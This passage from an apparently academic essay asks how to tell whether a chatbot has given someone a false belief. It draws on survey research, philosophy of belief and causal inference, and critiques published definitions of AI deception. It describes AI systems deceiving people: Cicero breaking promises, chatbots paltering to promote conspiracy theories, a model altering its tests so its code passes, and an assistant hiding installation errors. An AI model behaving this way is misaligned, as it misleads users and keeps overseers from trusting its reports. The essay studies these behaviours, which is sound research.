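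| Basic science (1,016 people) | 0.89, then 0.85 | 0.78, then 0.57 |
| Controversies about science and COVID-19 (1,016 people) | 0.84, then 0.79 | 0.78, then 0.64 |

Even complete certainty was a poor sign that someone firmly believed a falsehood. In the surveys on science and COVID-19, people who had been 100 per cent certain of a wrong answer to a controversial question were later, on average, 77 per cent certain of it. People who had denied that the world is warmer than it was a century ago later thought, on average, that it probably is. In another survey, 1,749 people chose which of four items the US government spends least on. Those who were wrong chose the same item again one to three weeks later about half the time, however certain they had been.

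Graham concludes that most wrong answers are either blind guesses or "miseducated" guesses. A miseducated guesser infers the falsehood from things she believes, as the Republican did, but does not firmly believe it. If other things come to mind next time, she may infer the opposite. *Misinformed?* (2021), a political science dissertation, likewise argues that common survey methods cannot distinguish confident false beliefs from incorrect guesses.

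Part of the instability comes from how people use the certainty scale. Graham gave half the respondents in his science surveys a short exercise about imaginary people guessing the price of petrol. One has no idea and might as well toss a coin, so he should report 50 per cent certainty. Another recently learned the answer and should report 99 per cent. The exercise took most people little more than a minute and raised the correlation between first and second reports of false beliefs from 0.149 to 0.205, which is still low.

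These results make a confidence threshold a less reliable test of deception. An evaluator who counts savers as deceived if they rate a falsehood above 80 will include some who would rate it below 50 a month later, even if nobody corrected them.

### When accuracy pays

Some people may not even think their answer is likely to be right. Partisans sometimes choose an answer they consider wrong to express support for their side, which researchers call expressive responding. Paying for correct answers gives them a reason to answer honestly. In a 2015 experiment that Graham describes, John Bullock and colleagues also paid people for answering "don't know". This payment was 1.2, 1.5 or 2 times what a random guess would earn on average. On a question with two options, someone who takes the smallest payment must think her best guess has at most a 60 per cent chance of being right. People who took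 the money evidently knew that they didn't know the answer, but Graham points out that we can only speculate about how certain the others were.

His own method measures this. At the end of the March 2020 survey on political facts and controversies, people chose between tickets for a prize draw with bonuses of up to $100. One ticket won if their answer was right, and the other won with a fixed chance. If someone would rather bet on her answer than take an 8 in 10 chance, but would rather take a 9 in 10 chance than bet on her answer, her credence is between 0.8 and 0.9. Both tickets offer the same prize, so how much she wants the money doesn't affect her choice, unlike Mara's choice about insurance, which depended on two unknowns.

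When Graham asked again months later without payment, people's remaining belief in their wrong answers was 0.62 for answers that suited their party and 0.42 for answers that did not. On the paid measure, the figures were 0.65 and 0.62, so the partisan difference almost disappeared. We cannot attribute this entirely to the money, because people made the paid choices in the same survey as their original answers, which left no time to learn or forget anything. But if people had endorsed convenient falsehoods mainly to support their side, the prospect of $100 should have lowered their measured belief in those falsehoods below 0.62, and it did not. They seem to have thought these claims more likely than not without being convinced of them.

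### Beliefs that hardly move

The same surveys found many settled beliefs. Among people who were 100 per cent certain of a correct answer about politics, such as who chairs the Federal Reserve, average belief in that answer was 0.98 when Graham asked again. For basic science the figure was about 0.96. Among everyone who knew that the Earth goes round the Sun, including those who were less than certain, average belief fell from 0.95 to 0.90. When Graham compared answers given by the same person, certainty about right answers still lasted better than certainty about wrong ones, so the difference is not simply due to some people being steadier than others.

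Converse found that people's loyalty to a political party was far more stable than their opinions on any policy the parties argued about.

People can also hold settled beliefs that are false. Many Americans wrongly thought that the Trump administration had cut the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) before the pandemic. Those who were 100 per cent certain of this still gave it an average probability of 0.86 when asked again later. For people who answered the same question correctly, the average probability they gave their answer fell from 0.75 to 0.54, barely better than a guess. Graham argues in *Trump's Big Lie* that most people who tell pollsters that the 2020 presidential election was stolen really believe it, and describes this as a rare confirmed case of widespread belief in misinformation.

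Surveys probably overstate the share of people's beliefs that are unsettled, because researchers choose questions on which people disagree or make mistakes. They don't run panels to check whether people still believe that they have two children or that their office is on the third floor. An AI system can deceive people about ordinary matters like these. If a travel assistant falsely tells a passenger that her train leaves at 9.40, and she has no reason to doubt it, her belief is likely to be as settled as most of her others. Surveys about politics and science give little reason to think otherwise, but they are more relevant when a chatbot leads someone to a conclusion she has hardly considered, as happened to Mara.

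### Three explanations of an unsteady answer

Some researchers treat unsteady answers as noise around a stable belief. In Graham's notation, a person's report is *p* + *ε*, where *p* is her true belief, a number from 0 to 1, and *ε* is an error that differs each time. Mara's true belief may have been 0.60 ever since the chatbot's remark, with an error of +0.10 when she wrote 70 and −0.05 when she wrote 55. If the errors are random, an evaluator who asked her often enough could average them out.

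But a person's average answer cannot show that she has a belief, because the average would exist even if she had none. Graham quotes the political scientist Robert Erikson, who in 1979 assigned a "true" attitude of 0.586 to people with no opinion about power and housing. This number was their probability of answering in favour. Erikson acknowledged that on this approach everyone has a true position by definition.

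Zaller and Feldman's theory suggests instead that people often have no specific opinion until somebody asks. If this applies to Mara, the chatbot gave her a new consideration, and she forms a rating from whatever comes to mind when she sees the questionnaire. There may then be no fact about whether she believed *p*, the proposition that her savings are guaranteed, while she was cooking dinner the night before. A dispositionalist could accept the same survey results but object that her lasting tendency to answer one way is already part of a belief.

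The third explanation is that people have definite beliefs, but different ones are available in different circumstances. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, argue that to explain what somebody does, we must know when she can use her information as well as what it is. One of their examples is a bank manager who turns the dials of a safe correctly. Such a manager might be unable to recite the combination if a colleague asked for it over lunch. In the published version, they represent a state of mind by an "access table", which assigns a batch of information to each purpose. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, use a separate set of credences for each condition in which the person makes a choice.

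Suppose Mara's uncle once lost money in a different fund. She has always known this, but it comes to mind only when she thinks about money she cannot afford to lose. A week after the chatbot's remark, part of her access table might look like this.

| What Mara is doing | Information she can use | Credence in *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a friend about the fund | No customer has ever lost money in it | 0.90 |
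| Filling in the evaluator's questionnaire | No customer has ever lost money in it, but investments can fall | 0.55 |
| Deciding where to keep her emergency reserve | Her uncle lost money in another fund | 0.30 |

The chatbot may have given Mara a false belief that she uses when she talks to friends, without changing the one she uses for her reserve. As with Rowbottom's context-sensitive credences, the schema for deception does not specify which belief counts. An evaluator who relies on the questionnaire has chosen the middle row, perhaps without noticing, and Mara may never again do anything that depends on that row.

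Mara may think of different things when talking to a friend who is about to invest than when talking to one who is merely curious. Whoever draws up the tables has to decide whether these conversations count as one purpose or two. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds models of this kind promising but calls the idea that people store information in separate "fragments" a crude simplification.

Experiments can sometimes tell these explanations apart. If random noise were the only problem, asking about American reporters first should not have nearly doubled the share of people willing to admit communist reporters. If a person's credences depend on the task, her answers should differ between tasks but stay fairly steady when she repeats the same task. If she has no view until asked, her answers should depend heavily on whatever has just come to mind.

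No survey can settle whether a belief is indeterminate, because philosophers who agree about everything a person would do may still disagree about what she believes. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, mentions someone who would say that a road runs north–south if asked in one way and east–west if asked in another. An access table would assign her two definite states, one for each way of asking. Schwitzgebel would describe her as in between believing and not believing that the road runs north–south. Steady answers would not settle the matter either, since Mara might say "yes, guaranteed" every week for ten years while keeping her reserve elsewhere.

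### Measuring what a chatbot has changed

Anyone who tests whether a chatbot gives people false beliefs has to deal with these problems. Suppose an evaluator recruits 1,000 savers and randomly assigns half to talk to the chatbot about the fund and half to talk to it about gardening. A week later, the average credence in *p* is 0.55 in the first group and 0.40 in the second. Because he assigned people at random, he can be fairly confident that the conversations about the fund caused the 0.15 difference.

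If the average rating among 500 people rises from 0.40 to 0.55, a researcher still does not know how many of them the chatbot deceived. All 500 may have moved from 0.40 to 0.55, in which case nobody reached a belief threshold of 0.8. Or 150 may have moved from 0.40 to 0.90 while the other 350 stayed at 0.40, which gives the same average. To find out, the researcher has to look at individual ratings, which are less reliable than the average.

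A month later, he might find that the 150 have dropped from 0.90 to 0.65. This could mean that they believed the falsehood and gradually stopped believing it, or that they were guessing all along. In one of Graham's surveys, with 1,983 people, wrong answers to controversial questions fell just as far, from 0.81 to 0.56, though he had not tried to persuade anyone.

Better methods of eliciting beliefs would help show how settled they are. In *Experimental Measurement of Misperception in Political Beliefs*, Carlson and Hill asked people to estimate, as probabilities, how randomly chosen survey respondents had voted in the 2016 presidential election. They paid people small amounts for accuracy and asked them both before and after showing them new information. An evaluator could replace the new information with a chatbot's remarks and ask a third time a few weeks later.

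Even then, the evaluator would have measured only what people bet on a survey answer, which is one row of an access table. Schwitzgebel warns that questionnaires "get at what you say, not at how you generally act". To learn whether the chatbot changed what savers do, the evaluator would also have to check whether those who talked about the fund were more likely to move their emergency money into it. If their ratings rose but they left their money where it was, he would have 500 people whose answers, like Mara's, didn't match their actions.

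## What "caused" means when the starting belief is unsettled

Suppose an evaluator has established what Mara believes a week after the chatbot's remark. He still has to work out what she would have believed without it. The remark caused her to believe *p*, the proposition that her savings are guaranteed, only if she believes *p* now and would not have believed it without the remark.

Mara's state before the remark is only a proxy for the state she would have been in without it. She rated *p* at 35 out of 100 beforehand and at 55 a week later, a rise of 20 points. But suppose newspapers reported that week that a similar fund had collapsed, and that without the chatbot's reassurance the news would have lowered her rating to 20. In that case, the remark made a difference of 35 points.

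### Compared with what?

The statistician Paul Holland explains in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) that an experimenter measures what a treatment does by comparing it with some alternative, so "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause". A different alternative can give a different answer. In Mara's case, the alternative might be that the chatbot tells her nothing about the fund, or that it tells her the whole truth, which is that no customer has lost money but nobody has promised to cover losses. If she would have stayed at 35 in the first case and fallen to 5 in the second, her rating of 70 straight after the remark is a rise of 35 points by the first comparison and 65 by the second.

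Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. A chatbot argued for the theory with some of them and against it with the others. In the first of four experiments, belief rose by an average of 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. There was no control group that discussed something else with the chatbot, because earlier experiments had found almost no change in such groups. The chatbot's arguments for the theory therefore raised belief by 13.6 points compared with where people started, but by 25.7 points compared with where they would have ended up if it had argued against the theory.

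*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested AI conversations about theories on the attempted assassination of Donald Trump against two comparison groups. One group received static information, and the other talked to an AI about an irrelevant topic. Comparing the conversations about the theories with the irrelevant ones shows the effect of the whole discussion, while comparing them with the static information shows what talking adds to reading.

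### Creating, sustaining and removing beliefs

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan distinguished eight kinds of deception. They called deception positive when the target gains or keeps a false belief, and negative when she loses a true belief or fails to gain one. Each of these four results accounts for two kinds, because the agent may either bring it about or merely allow it.

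An agent sustains a false belief if the target would have given it up "but for the act". Suppose another saver, Ruth, already believes that her savings are guaranteed. She is about to read her contract, which would show her that they are not, when the chatbot's remark reassures her and she puts the contract away. A questionnaire before and after the remark would show no change, yet the remark is the reason she still believes *p*. The encyclopedia adds that it may be enough if the target would have been more likely to lose the belief without the act.

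Strengthening a belief is not on Chisholm and Feehan's list. If a remark raises Ruth's confidence from 85 to 95, it has not given her the belief. But it may sustain the belief later, if she hears bad news about the fund that would have changed her mind at 85 but doesn't at 95.

Negative deception is more controversial. A saver who knows that nobody guarantees her money might hear the chatbot's remark and become unsure. She has lost a true belief without gaining a false one. Critics object that this makes her ignorant rather than mistaken, and so not deceived. The simple schema for deception also excludes her case, because it requires a false belief.

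Deception by omission requires the opposite comparison. If the chatbot notices Mara's mistake but doesn't correct it, we have to ask what she would have believed if it had. But a chatbot could have corrected many of its users' false beliefs, and few people would hold it responsible for all of them. A definition that covers omissions must therefore also specify when the chatbot should have spoken.

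### Nine combinations of before and after

The table shows whether a message gives someone a false belief, depending on her state before and after it. For now, I assume she would have stayed as she was without the message.

| Before the message | No belief afterwards | In between afterwards | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No belief | No | No settled verdict | Yes |
| In between | No | No settled verdict if she moved towards belief, otherwise no | No settled verdict |
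| Belief | No | No | No, because she already had it |

These verdicts depend on sharpenings, which are permissible ways of making a vague term exact. One sharpening of "believes" might require a rating of at least 50, and another at least 65. A message gives someone a belief on a sharpening if she meets its standard with the message and would not have met it otherwise. A verdict is settled if it is the same on every sharpening.

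Suppose Mara clearly lacked the belief at 35 and is in between at 55. The remark gave her the belief if the standard is 50 but not if it is 65, so there is no settled verdict. By contrast, someone who goes from in between to full belief certainly ends up with a false belief, but on a lenient sharpening she had it all along.

An indeterminate belief does not always make the causal question indeterminate. If someone is in between believing a claim and not believing it, and a message leaves her exactly where she was, the message has not given her a belief on any sharpening, even though nobody can say whether she has one. A message that takes her from full belief to somewhere in between has not given her a belief either.

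The bottom row changes if we drop the assumption that people's beliefs would otherwise have stayed the same. Ruth believed *p* before and after the remark, but without it she would have read her contract and stopped believing *p*, so the remark sustained her false belief. If reading the contract would only have left her between believing and not believing *p*, it would be unsettled whether the remark sustained her false belief.

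An evaluator has to apply the same sharpening to the person's state before and after the conversation. If he judged the earlier state by a strict standard and the later one by a lenient standard, he might conclude that a message that changed nothing had created a belief.

### Seventy small steps

Suppose the chatbot sends Mara 70 messages instead of making one remark, and each message raises her rating by half a point, taking it from 35 to 70. Which message caused her to believe *p*?

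If belief requires a rating of at least 60, she reaches it with the 50th message. That message affected only when she started to believe. Without it, the 51st would have taken her to 60, and she would still have ended the conversation at 69.5. The conversation as a whole made the difference to whether she believed, but no single message did, because the evaluator would have to remove 21 messages to keep her below 60.

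This happens even with an exact standard for belief. Without one, it is also unclear when Mara started believing. She started with the 30th message if the standard is 50, and with the 60th if it is 65. If every permissible standard is above 35 and no higher than 70, the conversation gave her the belief under all of them, but the message at which she started believing depends on the standard. If 80 is also a permissible standard, it is unsettled whether the conversation gave her the belief at all.

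An evaluator who judges messages one at a time could miss the deception. If the evaluator ignored changes of less than one point, none of the 70 messages would count as deceptive, even though together they quadruple Mara's squared error.

Checking each message for false statements might not help either. In the first three of Costello and colleagues' studies, the chatbots made about 35 claims per conversation. In the third, the researchers told the chatbot to use only accurate arguments. It still raised belief by an average of 4.55 points when it argued for the theories, the great majority of which were false, even though only about 6 per cent of its supporting claims were clearly false. Costello and colleagues think it paltered by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

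### When asking helps to form the belief

An evaluator might track Mara's progress by asking her for a rating after every message, but the questions could change how the messages affect her. Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2021), in *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, asked people to estimate the average of a stream of moving dots or numbers. Making a judgement partway through changed how much weight people gave to earlier and later evidence. These were simple perceptual and numerical tasks, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a conversation about savings.

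Even a single question may help form the belief it is meant to measure. Tumulty's point that describing people's attitudes can help shape them also applies when people describe their own. Someone may say "I don't mind feeding your cat while you are away" before she has fully accepted the idea, and having said it in public helps her accept it.

Tumulty also discusses an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans. A student reads out an essay that says a car's spark is produced in the carburettor. The teacher asks the class what he means, and someone replies, "He means the cylinder, sir." The student may not have had any such thought, but hearing the answer may enable him to have it. A questionnaire could affect Mara in a similar way. The chatbot told her only that no customer had ever lost money, but the question "Are your savings guaranteed?" may prompt her to infer that they are.

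Psychologists have found that asking people about their behaviour can change it. In a 2006 study by Williams, Block and Fitzsimons, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the proportion who reported exercising two months later from 14 to 26 per cent. The average effect in trials on health-related behaviour is much smaller, around a tenth of a standard deviation. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, warn that such changes can bias trials. These studies measured behaviour, so they only indirectly support the idea that a questionnaire can create a belief about an investment fund.

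Before talking to the chatbot, participants in Costello and colleagues' experiments described a conspiracy theory in their own words, gave reasons for believing and for doubting it, and rated a one-sentence version of it. This may have turned a vague suspicion into a more definite opinion. Both groups did these tasks, so the tasks cannot explain why the groups moved in opposite directions. But people who had not just thought through the theory might have responded differently to the chatbot.

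An evaluator can test for this by asking only half the savers about *p* before the conversation. If the remark raises the average rating by 15 points among those he asked and by 8 among those he didn't, nearly half its effect in the first group depends on the earlier question.

He still has to ask everyone at the end. If Mara does not conclude that her savings are guaranteed until she reads the question about it on the final questionnaire, both the remark and the questionnaire caused her belief, since she would not have formed it if either had been missing. The chatbot's ordinary customers do not fill in a questionnaire, so the same remark may leave many of them with no view about *p*.

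### One saver and many savers

Holland writes *Y_t*(*u*) for how a person *u* would respond to a treatment and *Y_c*(*u*) for how she would respond to the alternative. The treatment's effect on her is *Y_t*(*u*) − *Y_c*(*u*). If *u* is Mara and the response is her rating a week later, *Y_t*(*u*) is 55. Nobody can observe *Y_c*(*u*), the rating she would have given if the chatbot had not made the remark, because the chatbot did make it. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

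People often get around this problem by making assumptions. Someone who flicks a light switch on and off assumes that the room would have stayed dark if she had left the switch alone, and that earlier flicks do not change what later ones do. The second assumption would be unreasonable for Mara. An evaluator cannot make the remark to her, record the result and then return her to her original state to see what happens without it.

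A sudden change can still be good evidence of what caused one person's answer to change. One of Costello and colleagues' participants rated a theory about chemtrails at 49 before talking to the chatbot and at 99 straight afterwards. These conversations usually lasted only a few minutes, so it is hard to think of anything else that could have caused the jump. After a second conversation that corrected the chatbot's false claims, the same participant rated the theory at 10. The first conversation almost certainly caused the answer of 99, but it is less clear whether that answer expressed a belief.

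Smaller changes over longer periods are harder to attribute to a chatbot, since people's ratings often move without one. The usual solution is to assign people to groups at random and compare the averages. But Holland warns that if the effect varies widely between people, the average may be irrelevant to the person we care about. Costello and colleagues found such variation, estimating that the difference between arguing for a theory and arguing against it was 17.5 points for the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 points for the most persuadable.

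*Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2014) distinguishes what a drug does from whether it caused what happened to Ann, who has already taken it. A court may need to answer the second question, but data usually provide only upper and lower limits on the probability that the drug was the cause. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains that even average effects from randomised experiments cannot settle such questions, but knowing more about how the causes work can narrow the limits.

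*Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024) applies this reasoning to persuasion. Its "backward" persuasion rate is the proportion, among people who give a certain response after a message, who would not have given it otherwise. Suppose that in the randomised experiment with 500 savers who discuss the fund and 500 who discuss gardening, 250 of the first group and 100 of the second believe *p* a week later, by some agreed test. Ignoring chance differences between the groups, about 100 of the first group would have believed *p* anyway. If the remark never prevents anyone from believing *p*, the other 150 believe it because of the remark, and the backward rate is 150/250, or 60 per cent.

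Jun and Lee call the assumption that a message never has the opposite effect "no backlash". Without this assumption, 60 per cent is only a lower limit. The remark might have made all 100 people who would have believed *p* without it suspicious, while convincing 250 others, in which case the rate would be 100 per cent. If the evaluator knows only that Mara is one of the 250 people who believe *p* after the remark, the probability that it caused her belief is at least 60 per cent, but he cannot tell whether it did.

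Unsettled beliefs need not change the backward rate much. Suppose another 80 people in the fund group and 30 in the gardening group are in between. If the evaluator counts them all as believers, the totals become 330 and 130, and the backward rate is 200/330, or 61 per cent. The rate has hardly changed, though the number of people the chatbot deceived has risen from 150 to 200. The rate would have changed more if nearly all the people in between had been in the fund group.

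### Causing dispositions instead

One reply to these difficulties is that a causal claim can be definite even when a claim about belief is not. On the In-Between View, as Tumulty describes it, the most careful description of someone between believing and not believing lists her dispositions without classing her as either. Mara's dispositions changed after the remark. She would now tell a friend that her savings are guaranteed, and she no longer thinks she needs to read the fund's letters. If these changes would not have happened without the remark, the remark caused them, whether or not they amount to a belief.

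I think this reply is right about the causal claims, but different dispositions can lead to different verdicts. In Costello and colleagues' fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 raised people's belief in the theories by 23.2 points when it argued for them. The proportion who would publicly post in favour of a theory rose by only 8.8 percentage points, which might be due to chance. People's willingness to post could change, since the proportion who would post in favour fell by 23.9 points when the chatbots argued against the theories. An evaluator who looked at belief ratings would conclude that Claude had changed people, while one who looked at what people would post might not.

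A single disposition can also change without any deception. If the chatbot's developers paid Mara to tell her friends that her savings were guaranteed, they would cause her to be disposed to say something false, but they would not deceive her. To exclude this case, a definition would have to require that she also relies on *p* when nobody is paying her, or that she would be surprised to learn that *p* is false. Each added requirement brings the list closer to the dispositional stereotype for believing *p* and makes it more likely that Mara will meet some requirements but not others.

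## What existing definitions of AI deception assume about belief

Anyone who defines AI deception by its effect on people has to decide which of a person's answers and actions count as her belief. Researchers who have published definitions have made this choice, often while focusing on another question, such as whether an AI system can intend to mislead.

Mara is a useful test for these definitions because the facts about her support different answers to whether she believes *p*, the false proposition that her savings are guaranteed. Her confidence in *p* rose from 35 to 70 and then fell to 55. She leaves her main savings in the fund as though they were guaranteed, but keeps her emergency reserve elsewhere as though they were not.

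### "False beliefs" in the ordinary sense

In *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues count an AI system as deceptive if it engages in the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" while pursuing some goal besides truth. They chose this wording to avoid deciding whether AI systems literally have beliefs or goals. They argue that, for reducing risk, what matters is whether a system behaves in ways that people would call deceptive in a human. Their appendix compares dispositionalist and representationalist theories of belief, but only to ask whether AI systems have beliefs. They adopt no theory of what the misled person believes, and they describe false beliefs caused by AI as "easily observed".

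This is reasonable for many of their examples. Meta's AI system Cicero plays Diplomacy, a game of alliances and conquest. In one game it agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. A player who relies on such a promise and leaves himself undefended plainly believes it. Their example of the poker program Pluribus, which bluffed people into folding, is less clear. A player may fold because the program seems likely enough to have a strong hand that calling isn't worth the risk, without believing that it has one.

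The word "systematic" makes the verdict depend less on Mara's case. Suppose the chatbot makes its remark to 1,000 savers. Of these, 400 clearly come to believe *p*, 300 end up in between and 300 are unmoved. The chatbot regularly produces false beliefs, whatever we decide about the 300 in between. But if nearly all the savers end up like Mara, it is unclear whether the chatbot regularly produces false beliefs, just as it is unclear whether Mara has one.

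Two papers from 2026 describe what the system does in more detail. Shkolnikov considers Park and colleagues' definition useful for classifying risks but too coarse for explaining them. A language model may repeat a misconception because its training made those words likely, or it may choose a false statement because that statement is expected to mislead. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes fabricating false content from omitting relevant truths and from a third mechanism, which includes hedging that understates uncertainty. According to the paper, current benchmarks overwhelmingly target fabrication. They could therefore easily miss the chatbot's remark, because it is true. These distinctions help explain what the chatbot did, but they do not show whether Mara believes *p*.

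### A belief that makes an action rational

The 2025 survey *AI Deception* bases its definition on theories of animal signalling. An AI system sends a signal, and the receiver forms a belief *X* and then takes an action *A*. The signal is deceptive if

1. *A* actually or potentially benefits the system,
2. *A* is a rational response to *X*, under some model of how the receiver makes decisions, and
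3. *X* is out of line with what the system believes.

The survey focuses on the effects of signals so that researchers can detect deception by experiment without assuming that AI systems have intentions. But the third condition requires researchers to establish what the system believes. This condition also allows *X* to be true, whereas the survey's own summary describes deception as causing false beliefs. Sartre's prisoner would have deceived the guards under this definition if he stood to gain from sending them to the cemetery. The guards correctly believed that his comrade was there, and the prisoner did not believe it.

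The second condition resembles interpretivism, since it connects the receiver's belief to her action by assuming that she is roughly rational. The first condition identifies which action to explain, since the chatbot benefits when Mara leaves her savings in the fund, not when she keeps her reserve elsewhere. Leaving her savings there is rational if she believes *p*, but also if she thinks only that the fund is unlikely to fail, which may be true and may also be what the chatbot believes. An evaluator who models her as very cautious will be more inclined to say that she believes *p* than one who models her as comfortable with ordinary risks. The survey does not specify which model to use.

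The definition also assumes that the receiver forms some belief *X*, so it doesn't cover a receiver who is in between believing *X* and not believing it. For longer exchanges, the survey considers how the receiver's beliefs change over time, and calls the deception "sustained" if they persistently diverge from reality in a way that benefits the system. This could cover Mara's changing confidence, but someone would have to decide how large and how lasting the divergence must be.

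None of this matters much when the receiver is software, which the survey allows. The survey counts a model as deceptive if it modifies the tests for its own code so that the code passes. A testing program has no beliefs in the sense that philosophers argue about, but it reports a pass or a fail, and we can call that report its "belief" without creating any doubt about whether the model is deceptive.

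### Acting as though *p* were true

In 2023 Francis Ward and colleagues proposed a definition that replaces belief as a mental state with a pattern of behaviour. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, restate it and use it to decide which projects count as research on deception. In their restatement, an AI system deceives a target about *p* if

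1. it intentionally causes the target's decision or action,
2. the target believes *p*, and *p* is false, and
3. the system does not believe *p*.

In this restatement, believing *p* means acting as though one observes that *p* is true, when one would act differently if one observed that *p* was false. Starace and colleagues also say that the target "accepts" *p*, meaning that she acts as though she were certain of it. If someone would act the same way whether *p* was true or false, one cannot tell from her behaviour what she believes about it.

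Starace and colleagues favour this approach because it does not require claims about what goes on inside an AI system, and because researchers can test it by changing the system's inputs and watching whether its behaviour changes. These are good reasons for using it to decide what an AI system believes, but the definition also applies it to the person the system deceives. Neither reason applies to Mara, because few people doubt that she has beliefs and nobody can rerun her with different inputs.

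Suppose we nevertheless know what she would do if she saw a signed guarantee, and what she would do if she saw proof that there was none. Her decisions might look like this.

| Decision | What Mara does | If she saw a guarantee | If she saw there was none | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where to leave her main savings | In the fund | In the fund | Elsewhere | She believes *p* |
| Where to keep her emergency reserve | Elsewhere | In the fund | Elsewhere | She believes that *p* is false |
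| How much of her bonus to invest in the fund | Half | All | None | She believes neither |
| Which bus to take to work | The early one | The early one | The early one | Her behaviour does not show |

The test gives a definite result for each decision, but the results conflict. According to Starace and colleagues, Ward and colleagues' account implies that nobody can believe *p* and its opposite at the same time. We therefore can't say that Mara has one belief because of her savings and the opposite one because of her reserve. Requiring her to act on *p* in every relevant decision would mean that she does not believe *p*, but this requirement is far too strict. Under it, Ben, who read that the bridge was closed and drove towards it the next morning out of habit, would not believe that it was closed, even while he was complaining to his wife about the closure. The other option is to specify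 which decision counts.

The restatement does not do this, but its first condition suggests an answer. The system must intentionally cause a decision, so the natural decision to test is the one it intended to cause. Starace and colleagues explain intention by asking what the system would have done if the outcome had been certain anyway. Suppose the chatbot would have been just as willing to explain the contract in full if Mara had been going to stay in the fund whatever it told her. Then it made the remark to keep her there. Since she leaves her savings in the fund as though *p* were true, it deceived her. If it had instead been trying to get her to put her emergency reserve in the fund, it would have failed, and on this reading it would not have deceived her.

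This is probably the best way to apply the definition to Mara, but even a single decision can be a poor guide to belief. A man who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of rain may take his umbrella, as he would if he knew it would rain. If he knew it would stay dry, he would leave it at home. He therefore passes the test for believing that it will rain, though he thinks it probably won't. Mara's reserve may likewise reflect caution, since she might keep her emergency money elsewhere even if she were 90 per cent sure of *p*.

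The test can also miss a false belief that makes no difference to what someone does. Cicero played 40 games against 82 people who had not been explicitly told they were playing an AI, and no message in the games showed that anyone had recognised it as one. Starace and colleagues conclude that Cicero caused its opponents to accept something false about its identity. But an opponent who would have made the same moves and sent the same messages had he known it was an AI does not pass the test, even if he would be astonished to learn the truth.

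Beliefs can be hard to infer from behaviour. Starace and Soule developed a program for text-based role-playing games that inferred players' motivations and systems of belief from what they did and wrote. It was 98 to 100 per cent accurate about motivations but only 49 per cent accurate about beliefs. A whole system of beliefs may be harder to identify than one belief about a fund, so the test might work better for Mara.

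It should work best when the target has only one relevant decision to make. For example, Starace and colleagues discuss Solly, an AI that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. When Solly exaggerates the strength of its hand, the opponent's relevant decision is whether to challenge the bid. An evaluator can test that decision without worrying that the opponent treats the bid as true in one part of his life and false in another.

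### Overestimating what a system has done

Developers often train an AI system on people's judgements of its work, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a common form, people compare two examples of the system's work, and training makes the system more likely to produce the kind of work they prefer. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what happens when these people see only part of the system's work.

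They represent a person's belief as a set of probabilities, one for each thing that might have happened given what she saw. From these they calculate how good the result looks to her on average, *G*_obs, and compare it with how good it really is, *G*. Her overestimation error is

*E*⁺ = max(0, *G*_obs − *G*).

Lang and colleagues base their definition of "deceptive inflation" on Park and colleagues' definition of deception. A system shows deceptive inflation relative to another way of behaving if, on average, it makes people overestimate its work more and makes its work look better to them. The greater overestimation corresponds to the false beliefs in Park and colleagues' definition, and the better appearance corresponds to the outcome the system pursues instead of the truth.

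In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and can hide its error messages. Suppose that a failed installation is worth −4 to the user, or −5 if the errors are hidden, and no attempt is worth 0. The assistant fails and hides the errors, so the user sees nothing about the installation in the log. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80 per cent chance that it never tried. She therefore values the result at 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0 = −1, which is 4 too high. If the assistant had shown her the errors, she would have correctly valued its work at −4. Hiding them increased her error and made the assistant's work look better, which is deceptive inflation.

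This verdict can follow even if the user has no mistaken opinion about what happened. If she were more suspicious and thought there was a 60 per cent chance that the assistant had hidden a failure, her best guess would be right. But she would estimate the result's value at −3, which is still 2 too high, and she would still prefer it to a failure she could see.

This departure from ordinary talk about belief is harmless when Lang and colleagues predict what training will encourage. In their model, a person's feedback depends on how good she expects the result to be, not on whether she believes that the installation failed. They prove that, if she always sees the same thing in the same circumstances, training on her feedback can go wrong in only two ways. When the system that looks best to her is not really the best, it either shows deceptive inflation or gives up real value to keep her from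 underestimating it, compared with the best system that does not look best.

They also acknowledge that their model of how people choose is false in practice, but they expect the real problems to be at least as bad as the ones they describe. They note that people do not form beliefs about every detail of a complex situation, and suggest modelling only people's expectations about the features that matter to them.

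Their model doesn't cover Mara's case, because it assumes that a system cannot influence what people observe just by telling them things. They leave for later the problem of an AI that manages someone's assets and falsely assures her that the assets are growing. But we can extend their measure to Mara. Suppose a guaranteed fund is worth 100 to her and one without a guarantee is worth 60. With a credence of 0.35 in *p*, she values the fund at 60 + 40 × 0.35 = 74, which is 14 too much. With a credence of 0.70 she values it at 88, which is 28 too much, and a week later she values it at 82, which is 22 too much. The chatbot therefore shows deceptive inflation compared with one that told her nothing and left her at 0.35.

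This verdict requires a precise credence, though not a threshold for belief. If Mara's confidence is a range, and the remark moves it from 0.3–0.8 to 0.5–0.7, her overestimate goes from 12–32 to 20–28, and the measure does not determine whether it rose. Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, small mistakes about people's beliefs lead to only small mistakes about what they want. This is reassuring if we put Mara's credence at 0.70 when it is really 0.68, but not if there is no fact about where in a wide range it lies.

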